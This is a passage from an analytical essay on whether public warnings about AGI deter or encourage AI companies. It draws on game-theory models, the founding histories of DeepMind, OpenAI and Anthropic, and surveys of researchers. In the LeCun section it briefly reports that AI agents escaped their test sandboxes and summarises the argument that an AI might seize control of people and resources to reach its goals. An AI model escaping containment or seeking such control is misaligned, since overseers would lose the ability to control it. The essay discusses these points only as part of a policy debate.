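If each company independently has a 16 percent chance of going ahead with AGI, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent with four companies and 82 percent with ten. This holds even if none of them is greedy and their estimates of AGI's value are right on average. Competition adds to the danger. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer who always skips safety, and that developer wins.

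A warning could lower *P* by persuading some companies to leave the field or by lowering every company's estimate. If five of the ten, chosen at random, were to leave, the chance that someone builds would fall only from 82 to 58 percent. If the five were the most doubtful companies, which seems more likely, it would hardly fall, because they weren't going to build anyway. But if the warning lowered every company's estimate by 1, the chance would fall to 21 percent. Convincing the optimistic companies therefore matters far more than adding to the others' doubts.

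The calculation assumes that each company trusts its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a rational builder would consider why nobody else had gone ahead, and would require a higher estimate before acting. In one of their examples, the required estimate is 0.54 when two parties could act and 1 when four could. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise objects to treating the curse as a flaw in every kind of agent. A public expert warning could help by showing an optimistic builder how unusual their optimism was.

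Bostrom and colleagues also propose a norm that people who disagree with the group may keep their view but should accept its decision about whether to act. One builder who rejects the norm is enough to defeat it, and that builder could cite precedents such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. The concession is less reassuring about AGI, because mistakes matter more when nobody can undo them.

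AI companies read the same research and hire from one another, so ten companies may make only three or four independent judgments. They also profit from optimism, which pushes all their estimates in the same direction.

### When only one company feels the disapproval

The two companies in the earlier game faced the same social penalty for racing. In practice, one might recruit from universities where people despise AGI work, while the other has a founder who enjoys the notoriety. Without any penalty, the payoffs are as before: 3 each if both pause, 2 each if both race, and, if only one races, 4 for that company and 0 for the other. The table shows the outcomes when companies A and B face different penalties.

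| Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Stable outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | Both race | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | A pauses, B races | 0 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | Both pause | 3 | 3 |

If B faces no penalty for racing, it races whatever A does. With a penalty of 1.5, A would like a mutual pause, but B won't pause. A then gets 0.5 from racing and 0 from pausing, so it races too, and disapproval lowers its payoff without changing its choice. Raising A's penalty to 2.5 makes A pause, but B still races and takes the lead unopposed.

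The third row has a more hopeful outcome. A pauses whatever B does, and B now gets 2.8 from racing alone and 3 from pausing, so B pauses too, even though its penalty of 1.2 is less than half of A's. Strong disapproval of one company can thus lead both to pause, provided that the less sensitive company feels at least a little of it. If B's penalty were below 1, it would still race.

A pause by one company may do some good even if its rivals continue. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Gan modelled three companies that each devote half their computing power to capabilities research, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three cut that share almost to zero, the chance falls to 6 percent. If only one does, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the chance falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three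 pause. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario and chose other inputs for illustration, so the comparison is more informative than the exact figures.

### Who fills the empty post

The people who mind disapproval most are likely to leave first, and they may be the same people who asked for more safety tests. Imagine a company with 100 researchers, 30 of whom regularly raise concerns about safety. After a public warning, 20 of those 30 resign. The warning also discourages careful applicants, so only 2 of the 20 replacements tend to raise concerns, and the total who do so drops from 30 to 12. If the replacements are as able as the people who left, the company will work as fast as before but with less care.

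Research on pay gives the replacement argument some support. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, found that work people regard as immoral pays more, and that people who are more willing to act immorally are more likely to take it.

A researcher thinking of resigning can apply the argument to their own case. The effect of resigning depends on how their work differs from their replacement's, so if the replacement would be equally able but less careful, resigning does harm. But everyone at the company can reason this way, including people who never raise a concern and simply like the job. Anyone who reasons this way also treats each resignation as a separate event. If Granovetter is right that people watch one another before they act, one departure may lead to several more, and a company that can easily replace 1 researcher may be unable to replace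 60.

### Scarce researchers, extra months and law

How easily a company can replace researchers depends on the work. Benson-Tilsen points out that some research depends mainly on very difficult ideas that few people can have. When one of those people refuses to take part, a higher salary may only attract someone less able or draw an equally able person from a rival. He thinks this matters less for large-scale AI work, where money can buy computing power and many experiments. Refusals may also matter less over time. Gan's model assumes that AI systems do more and more of the research, and a company that needs fewer researchers is hurt less when they refuse.

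Refusals may still delay a company by some months, and that could matter. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays all three companies by a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, because safety research continues in the meantime. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and start again, and under some conditions the leader does best to pause until either safety research or its rival has caught up. Disapproval might persuade a leading company to pause in this way, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AGI. But the same paper shows that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, since a firm can then build up a longer lead before its rival responds.

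Disapproval might also lead to laws, which bind people who don't care what others think. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, compared the campaign to make investors sell fossil fuel shares with earlier campaigns against tobacco, apartheid South Africa, arms, gambling and pornography. The direct effect on share prices was small. But according to AlterNet (2013), Caldecott told reporters that campaigners had successfully lobbied for restrictive laws in every case in the study. That doesn't prove that stigma produced the laws, since public anger could have produced both. A University of Cambridge report also records the opposing view that selling the shares is a hollow gesture.

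Drug companies compete fiercely to reach the market first, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that they rarely do so by neglecting safety, because regulators require extensive testing before a sale and companies are liable for unsafe products. In the two-company game, once disapproval had made company A pause, a legal penalty of 1.2 would stop a company B that was indifferent to disapproval, just as a social penalty of that size would stop one that was not. B would have to be unable to escape the legal penalty by lobbying or moving abroad.

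## The case that warnings draw people and money into building AGI

In the games described so far, every company was already working on AGI, so at worst a warning would fail to slow them down. But a warning may also bring in new companies. Anyone who warns that AGI could end the world implies that it is possible, perhaps soon, and that whoever builds it will have a lot of power. Some listeners will conclude that they should build it first, much as physicists who feared a German atomic bomb urged the American government in 1939 to support work on uranium.

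### From fear to founding a company

Fear alone does not lead anyone to found an AI company. The founder must also believe that someone else will build AGI anyway, and that their own company would do it more safely. Suppose a founder cares only about preventing a catastrophe. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if the founder's company builds AGI first, *b* the chance if anyone else does, and *q* the chance that someone else will build it if the founder stays out. Staying out carries a risk of *qb* and building first a risk of *a*, so the founder should build if

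*q* > *a*/*b*.

If the founder puts *a* at 25 percent and *b* at 40 percent, building looks better whenever the chance that others go ahead is above 62.5 percent. If the founder's company has an even chance of beating a rival, that threshold rises to 77 percent.

The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a warning can backfire. If a warning persuades the founder that AGI is twice as dangerous in anyone's hands, *a* and *b* become 50 and 80 percent, and the threshold stays at 62.5 percent. A founder who is 95 percent sure that others will build AGI, and confident of beating them, now expects to cut the risk by 26 percentage points instead of 13, so a more frightening warning gives this founder a stronger reason to take part. To discourage them, a warning must either lower *q*, by persuading them that others will hold back, or raise *a* to *b*, by persuading them that their AGI would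 be no safer than anyone else's.

### Yudkowsky and DeepMind

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn about superintelligence, with speeding up AGI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Benson-Tilsen later worked. In a post of 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot interpreted the post as a retort to a critic. Altman knew first-hand why he had started OpenAI, but he was never at DeepMind, so his claim about its funding is probably second-hand.

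His claim about DeepMind has some support. Sam Alton also reports in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Shane Legg, one of those founders, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he had worried about AGI safety since well before the company existed. He told TIME that he would often talk about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it posed, to see how people reacted, and that many found it "completely bonkers".

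On the podcast, Legg traced his expectations to about 2001, when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and AI enthusiast. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, and Legg reasoned that someone would then find algorithms able to use them. This hopeful forecast had already persuaded him that AGI was coming, so it doesn't follow that fear led him to build it.

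Legg also recalled that DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired in about 2013, would agree to work on safety only part-time because he feared that dropping capabilities research would hurt his career. At that time, people could lose standing among their peers for taking the danger seriously.

### Why OpenAI's founders went ahead

A lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, made public the emails in which the founders gave their reasons for starting it. In the earliest message in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would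 belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement".

In the terms used above, Altman put *q* close to 1 and *a* below *b*. Musk agreed. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be really bad news, because he believed its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. That April he called AI a double-edged sword that no single company or person should control, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Years later, Musk said he helped start OpenAI because of a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds, but his biographer dates the quarrel to 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded.

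The emails are better evidence than later interviews because the founders wrote them to one another while setting up the company. They leave little doubt that fear shaped the project, but part of that fear was of Google. Even if Altman had thought AGI was harmless and merely very valuable, he would still have had a reason to want someone other than Google to own it. He might have struggled to pay for the project, though, since Musk was the one who insisted on announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not.

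Fear also helped with hiring. In early 2016 OpenAI was offering recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one Facebook researcher it wanted was earning $800,000. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman expected DeepMind to make huge counteroffers, but he told Musk that the recruits felt great and were saying DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Schneider and colleagues found that immoral work pays more. OpenAI was relying on the reverse, that people who believed AGI was dangerous, and that OpenAI would handle it better than Google, might work there for less. It didn't rely on this entirely, and raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch.

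### Anthropic's break with OpenAI

The seven founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in December 2020 after disagreements over how to build AI, according to Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026). They have said they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that they also believe leading on safety requires building advanced models, not only theory and papers. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026), half of their founding thesis was that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reached the front. Altman had reasoned in much the same way about Google. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also hoped that Anthropic's existence would make other organisations more like it, which would reduce *b* as well as *a*.

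Much of Anthropic's early money came from people worried about AI. The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* reports that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backed the first funding round, and that Sam Bankman-Fried later invested $500 million. It links all three to effective altruism, a movement that tries to make charitable giving do as much good as possible. But Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested tens of millions of dollars in the first round, so Anthropic could raise some money outside the movement.

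Amodei has given another motive. In a 2025 podcast interview recounted in the Israeli newspaper Globes' *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם*, he said that he entered AI to solve complex problems in biology, and founded a company because his earlier employers had not focused enough on the impact he wanted. Fear helps to explain why the seven left OpenAI and who first funded them, but it explains much less about why they were building AI at all, since they were already doing so before they left.

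### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics think companies warn about AGI to sell it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that AGI became central to AI companies' marketing, and that talk of human extinction helps them by making flawed systems seem all-powerful. It describes a "Streisand effect", in which trying to hold something back draws attention to it, and says such talk also reinforces the idea of an arms race with China. In its view, the people most vocal about extinction "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development as anything". Its only source for that sentence is an article about Hinton's fears, which is weak support for such a large claim.

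The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, and that drastic measures against it could make things much worse. Their criticism applies even when the person giving the warning has nothing to sell.

If warnings of extinction attract investors, a company should emphasize them when it raises money. Anthropic sought money from investors in October 2026, when it published the prospectus for its share sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* found that nearly a third of the document discussed risks of all kinds. But a company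 selling shares must tell buyers what could go wrong, so the length is little evidence that Anthropic thought such warnings would attract them. In thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found only a brief mention of existential risk and judged that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. If he is right, its managers did not expect fear of extinction to raise the share price.

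The same fear could still help attract customers and recruits. The website The State of AI argues that this fear has set Anthropic apart as the careful company for five years.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, replied to the charge by writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and might gain if his warning made the whole industry look more powerful. But that would be an indirect way to make money for someone who had just given up his Anthropic shares.

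A sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. According to The State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. The company's warnings therefore probably helped recruit him, whether or not anyone intended them to.

Warnings could also help a company get rules that suit it. In June 2015 Altman planned to hold back a letter on regulation until OpenAI was under way, when he expected more people to support it. He may have been seeking an advantage, or he may have wanted people to take the letter seriously. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic and other safety advocates had so far focused on transparency laws, limits on chip exports and data about AI's effects on work. Export limits hold back Chinese rivals. Transparency laws bind Anthropic itself, though a large company can comply more easily than a small one. These requests, too, might reflect self-interest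 or sincere concern, and critics have made a similar charge of self-interest against the safety proposals of 2026.

### Would the companies have existed anyway?

When the podcast's host asked Legg whether DeepMind had mainly sped up AI, he answered, "I think we have accelerated capabilities." But he thought much of the progress would have come before long anyway. DeepMind had not created ImageNet, which did a lot to attract investment, and researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has a very similar one. Legg has an interest in this answer because it makes him less responsible, but simultaneous discovery is common in science.

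The replacement argument applies to founders as well as staff. Anyone who thinks a resignation achieves nothing, because someone else will take the post, should also suspect that someone else would have started a company like OpenAI. They could reply that founders are much scarcer than engineers, which is plausible because few people in 2015 could promise $1 billion. But in that case, a warning that deterred even one founder would also have a large effect.

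An additional company can make the race more dangerous even if it doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, a team with no rivals takes complete precautions, since it will win anyway. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, going from two fully hostile teams to three raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 percent (with *μ* = 1). If the three teams are half as hostile, the risk is 33 percent. Musk's fear that DeepMind would win was hostility of this kind. A warning that convinces founders that a rival's AGI would be a catastrophe may therefore increase the danger both by adding a team and by making the teams more hostile.

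To show that warnings sped up AGI on balance, someone would have to count the people they put off as well as those they drew in. The people put off are harder to count, because those who never joined an AI company seldom leave a trace, whereas founders give interviews. It would also help to know what the founders and their first investors had planned before they heard the warnings, and how far behind other groups were on the main technical advances. If a rival was three months from the same result, the company that got there first brought it forward by about three months.

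Researchers could test whether warnings draw people into building AGI with an experiment like the one in Riyadh. They could randomly assign computer science graduates to read a neutral forecast of AGI, the same forecast with an appeal for care, or the forecast with an appeal not to build it, and later compare how many in each group had applied to AI companies. The neutral version would be essential because Legg's experience with Kurzweil's book suggests that a forecast can draw people in without any warning.

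### "Handle this carefully" and "do not build this"

Appeals for care don't undermine the founder's reasons for building AGI. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that giving away OpenAI's research could be very dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another of the founders, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Both writers discussed how to build it, and neither suggested stopping.

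Amodei's January 2026 essay, a more recent warning of this kind, describes the coming period as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Mowshowitz objects in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei, by saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless, in effect commits himself to racing. A reader who accepts that AGI is inevitable has set *q* at 1 and has only to decide who should build it. Careful people are likely to conclude that they should.

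An appeal not to build AGI at all gives a listener reason to doubt both of the founder's beliefs. If it includes an explanation of why nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe, a listener who accepts it has no reason to think their own company would do better. If many respected researchers make the appeal together, the listener may also doubt that others will go ahead. Such an appeal would have weakened OpenAI's advantage in hiring, because recruits who wanted to do the right thing would have had a reason to work elsewhere.

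However, people can accept that AGI is dangerous and still ignore a request not to build it. Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in 2023 and founded xAI the same year. Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind and OpenAI is a poor test of whether people would ignore such a request, because at the time his own institute hoped to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. He published his demand for a worldwide shutdown in March 2023, when Anthropic, the youngest of the three companies, was already two years old. When the founders of these companies decided to try to build AGI, none of them had heard a large body of respected researchers say that nobody should.

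## How far the leading researchers agree

Benson-Tilsen's argument depends on leading researchers agreeing almost unanimously that AGI is extremely dangerous and that nobody should build it. In surveys, most AI researchers take the danger seriously, but they disagree about its size, and few ask for a halt.

### How large researchers think the danger is

The usual baseline is a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to wipe out humanity or disempower it just as severely and permanently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Across several wordings, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. Vox's *Thousands of AI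 experts are torn about what they've created* adds that many people who thought a very bad outcome was likely also thought a very good one was likely. A researcher who gives AGI a 10 percent chance of killing everyone may still want to build it because they expect it to cure most diseases.

Only about 14 percent of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in the risk. If other sceptics also declined, the results overstate how worried the field was.

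In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked 4,260 people who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did not ask for probabilities. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues offer this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. But the question recorded only each person's greatest worry, and someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Even so, adding every answer about loss of control, disempowerment, unsafe AI or very advanced AI brings the total to 12 percent at most.

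The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The answers the team analysed came from about 4 percent of the people invited. They date from June and July 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

Two newer surveys put the danger at roughly the level of the 2023 baseline. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each early survey. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will have killed more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, according to Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks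 from AI*.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher. Asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9 percent chose misuse by people and 20.4 percent chose AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend.

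A researcher at an AI company who looks up these surveys will find that the typical expert thinks catastrophe unlikely, though most engineers would abandon a bridge with even a 5 percent chance of collapse. The surveys don't show the near-unanimity found among the critics of "Proof by Intimidation".

### Support for going slower

Three of the surveys also asked what developers should do.

| Survey | Who answered | Choice offered | Result |
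|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, mid-2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, 77% of them at universities or research organisations | Whether to develop AI as quickly as possible | About 40% against, 29% in favour |
| AAAI, published in 2025 | 475 people, 67% of them academics | AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, or the direct pursuit of AGI | 77% for an acceptable balance, 23% for AGI |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | The right pace for the most advanced AI | 39.2% slower, 15.7% a temporary pause, 25.5% the present pace |

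Tech Brew (2025) reported the UCL figures on pace, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* described the AAAI sample. A developer could choose the first option in the AAAI survey and keep building AGI, since every company believes its own product strikes an acceptable balance. The result therefore doesn't show that a large majority opposes building AGI.

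The Cybernews poll is the best evidence that researchers now favour restraint. In it, 54.9 percent chose either slower development or a temporary pause, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Only 40 percent rejected developing AI "as quickly as possible" in the UCL survey, as anyone who wants a slowdown should have, so opinion may have shifted in two years.

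The evidence for a shift is weak, though. The poll had 103 respondents, so chance could move the result by about ten points either way, even if Cybernews had picked them at random from the whole field. It also ran weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the news.

Researchers may still agree more easily about pace than about danger. In their written explanations, both the optimists and the pessimists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel accepted that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Someone who puts the danger at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can therefore both sign a request for more time, though they are unlikely to agree on a ban. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise asked for tools to slow automated AI research, not for a halt.

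Researchers who worry about AGI do not always want restraint. In the UCL survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These are group figures, so the people who named those worries may not be the ones who wanted speed. Still, the pattern fits the reasoning of OpenAI's founders, who feared AGI and set out to build it first.

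Most respondents to these surveys work at universities, so the answers reflect the views of likely critics better than those of AI developers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more inclined to think the public worries too much about AI.

Familiarity with safety research also seems to matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey by Field, found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If learning about the arguments makes people worry, patient explanation could bring researchers closer to agreement, but it may be that people who were already worried read more about safety.

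According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Field also asked when humanity should build AGI and offered four answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Asking the staff of the leading companies this question would test Benson-Tilsen's premise far better than asking them for the odds of extinction, because their answers would show what they think others should do.

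### The three Turing Award winners

Surveys count a doctoral student and a founder of the field equally, but a researcher looking for reassurance will give the founder's view more weight. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are split. Hinton has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 percent, and Bengio also warns of catastrophe. Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction and considers Dario Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, October 2026).

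LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He gave several of his reasons at a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, as the Korean reporter 박 (2026) described in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He said it learns from stored information and understands the physical world poorly, so he expects that capable robots will need an entirely new kind of system that can predict what happens next. He also thinks AI will improve gradually, in one field after another, rather than suddenly become powerful enough to rule humanity.

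Yann LeCun regards safety as ordinary engineering. Companies can adjust language models so that they do not give dangerous answers, and he thinks that with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. When AI agents recently escaped from their test environments, he blamed leaky "sandboxes", the sealed-off computer systems in which companies run such tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He also argues that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence (*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*). On this view, a very intelligent machine would have no urge to take over unless someone built one in.

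People who warn about AGI reply to the last argument that a machine does not need an urge to dominate if control over people and resources would help it reach almost any other goal. They answer the comparison with jets by arguing that aircraft became safe because investigators could study each crash, whereas nobody could study a disaster that killed everyone. LeCun can answer that gradual progress will produce small accidents first. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how gradual the progress will be. His exception for mathematics and software matters here because AI research consists largely of those two, so a system that is good at both could speed up progress in all the fields where it is still weak.

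LeCun has a commercial reason to call today's language models a dead end, since AMI Labs is working on an alternative, but he doubted that larger versions of existing systems would lead to AGI long before that work began. Fortune (2025) noted that more than three-quarters of the respondents to the AAAI survey shared his doubt. By October 2026, 52.4 percent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3 percent thought it already existed. The questions differed, so the figures don't measure a decline exactly. A person can also agree with LeCun about language models and still agree with Hinton about the danger of a true AGI.

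Whether LeCun is right hardly matters to Benson-Tilsen's argument. A researcher who wants to keep working needs only a dissenter too eminent for colleagues to ridicule, and LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is eminent enough.

### What disagreement among experts means

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this split in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that experts disagree and argue that this is itself a bad sign, because experts in a mature technical field do not differ so widely about what a machine will do. They contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. They write that roughly 100 out of 100 of its scientists would have said that a global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe.

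In most fields, Yudkowsky and Soares continue, a lack of understanding protects people. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb, because building one requires understanding how it works. But AI developers "grow" their systems by training them and do not understand the results in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs in the same way. They argue that if two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warned that the bombs might be spreading radiation that would kill distant civilians, and the other third called this ridiculous, nobody would find the disagreement comforting.

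This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a lack of consensus proves AGI safe, but the contrast with the Manhattan Project is weaker. The figure of 100 out of 100 is a guess about the effects of a war fought with finished weapons. AI researchers might agree just as widely that a hostile superintelligence would be a catastrophe. They disagree about whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether it would be hostile. Physicists in 1943 could have disagreed in the same way about whether a nuclear war would happen. Their agreement about the danger also did not settle whether they should build the bomb.

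Yudkowsky and Soares sensibly advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves, but "Proof by Intimidation" relies on people deferring to experts who agree. When the ten specialists agree on a diagnosis, the patient doesn't have to study medicine. If three specialists split two to one, the patient has to study their reasons or choose whichever doctor they prefer. A researcher with a large salary has a strong reason to prefer the experts whose views let them keep working.

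### Clever people who do nothing

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubts that more intelligence would produce agreement. About 11 million people have an IQ above 145, the commenter writes, and almost none of them, including the leading mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years ago this could have been explained by their never having thought about AI, but most of them must have heard the warnings by now. The commenter concludes that intelligence adds surprisingly little to strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them. On this view, human intelligence amplification would do little to correct humanity's poor strategic judgement, and might make things worse by creating more and harder problems.

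The figure of 11 million is based on a world average IQ of 100, but another commenter pointed out that this average comes from the richest and healthiest countries. With a global average of 90, the number falls to about a million, and a later country-by-country estimate came to several million, but the objection holds for any of these figures.

It depends much more on what inaction means. Someone who hears the warnings and carries on with number theory may have judged them wrong, but may equally believe them and have nothing useful to add, in their own view, or be waiting for others to move first. Granovetter's warning against inferring a crowd's attitudes from its behavior applies here too. Few of the millions of very intelligent people have studied AI safety, and in Field's survey the experts who knew least about it worried least. The critics in "Proof by Intimidation" also know more about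 AI than the builders do, but most very intelligent people don't.

In an answer that appears to be his, Benson-Tilsen calls this a good question and tentatively expects to conclude that amplification is still very valuable. But he accepts that it would also be valuable to influence traits other than intelligence, for example through good parenting, and to improve the culture in which more intelligent children would grow up. He had already raised a version of the problem in his essay, where he writes that a three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, and that amplification might likewise be disastrous for humanity if it raised IQ without wisdom.

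These concessions weaken his hope that a more intelligent population would turn against AGI on its own. They matter less for a warning from people alive today, who could explain the danger to their peers instead of waiting for them to notice it. Meanwhile, a researcher at an AI company can take the silence of famous scientists as approval, which may be another case of pluralistic ignorance.

### Telling people what experts think

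If researchers did agree, someone would still have to publicize their agreement, and the best evidence on the effect of doing so comes from climate science. In 2024 Večkalov and colleagues published an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Others read the same message plus a statement that most climate scientists also consider it a crisis. A comparison group read neither message.

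The basic message made people's estimates of the agreement among scientists more accurate, raising them by roughly half a standard deviation. That put the average reader above about two-thirds of the comparison group. The message raised people's own belief in climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, which put the average reader above at most 54 percent of the comparison group. It did not directly increase support for public action, and adding the statement about a crisis had no further effect.

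A message about AGI would resemble the addition more than the basic message, because people would have to accept a judgement about urgency as well as a fact. There would also be much less agreement to report. In 2026 a campaigner could honestly write, based on 103 answers, that more than half of AI researchers want to slow down or pause, and an opponent could just as honestly write that only 3 percent of AI researchers worry most about existential risk. Readers who had assumed from years of headlines that most experts expect extinction might be less worried after reading the opponent's claim.

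The AI study closest to these experiments is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed people who attended a Harvard event. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5 percent, three times the average among researchers in 2023. People who come to such an event are mostly worried already, so any change in their views is weak evidence of how a sceptic would respond.

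The public may not need much persuading either. In a Politico poll in September 2026, about half of adults in each of six Western countries preferred a pause in AI development, and more than half saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză*, Dima (2026) adds that the public regards the researchers' warnings as genuine.

A climate message tells the public what distant specialists think, whereas a message about AI researchers' views would tell AGI developers what their former teachers, future employers and colleagues think. That could make it far more powerful, as it was for the men in Riyadh. But those men learned that most of their neighbours agreed with them. A developer who reads the Cybernews poll learns that a quarter of researchers are content with the present pace, which is enough for someone who wants to keep the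 job to feel they are not alone.

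## Whether biologists' warnings have stopped biological research

Biologists have agreed much more about certain dangerous experiments than AI researchers have about AGI, and several times since 1974 they have publicly asked one another to stop. Most did stop, at least for some months. It is harder to tell how long they would have held back if funders and courts had not become involved.

### Recombinant DNA

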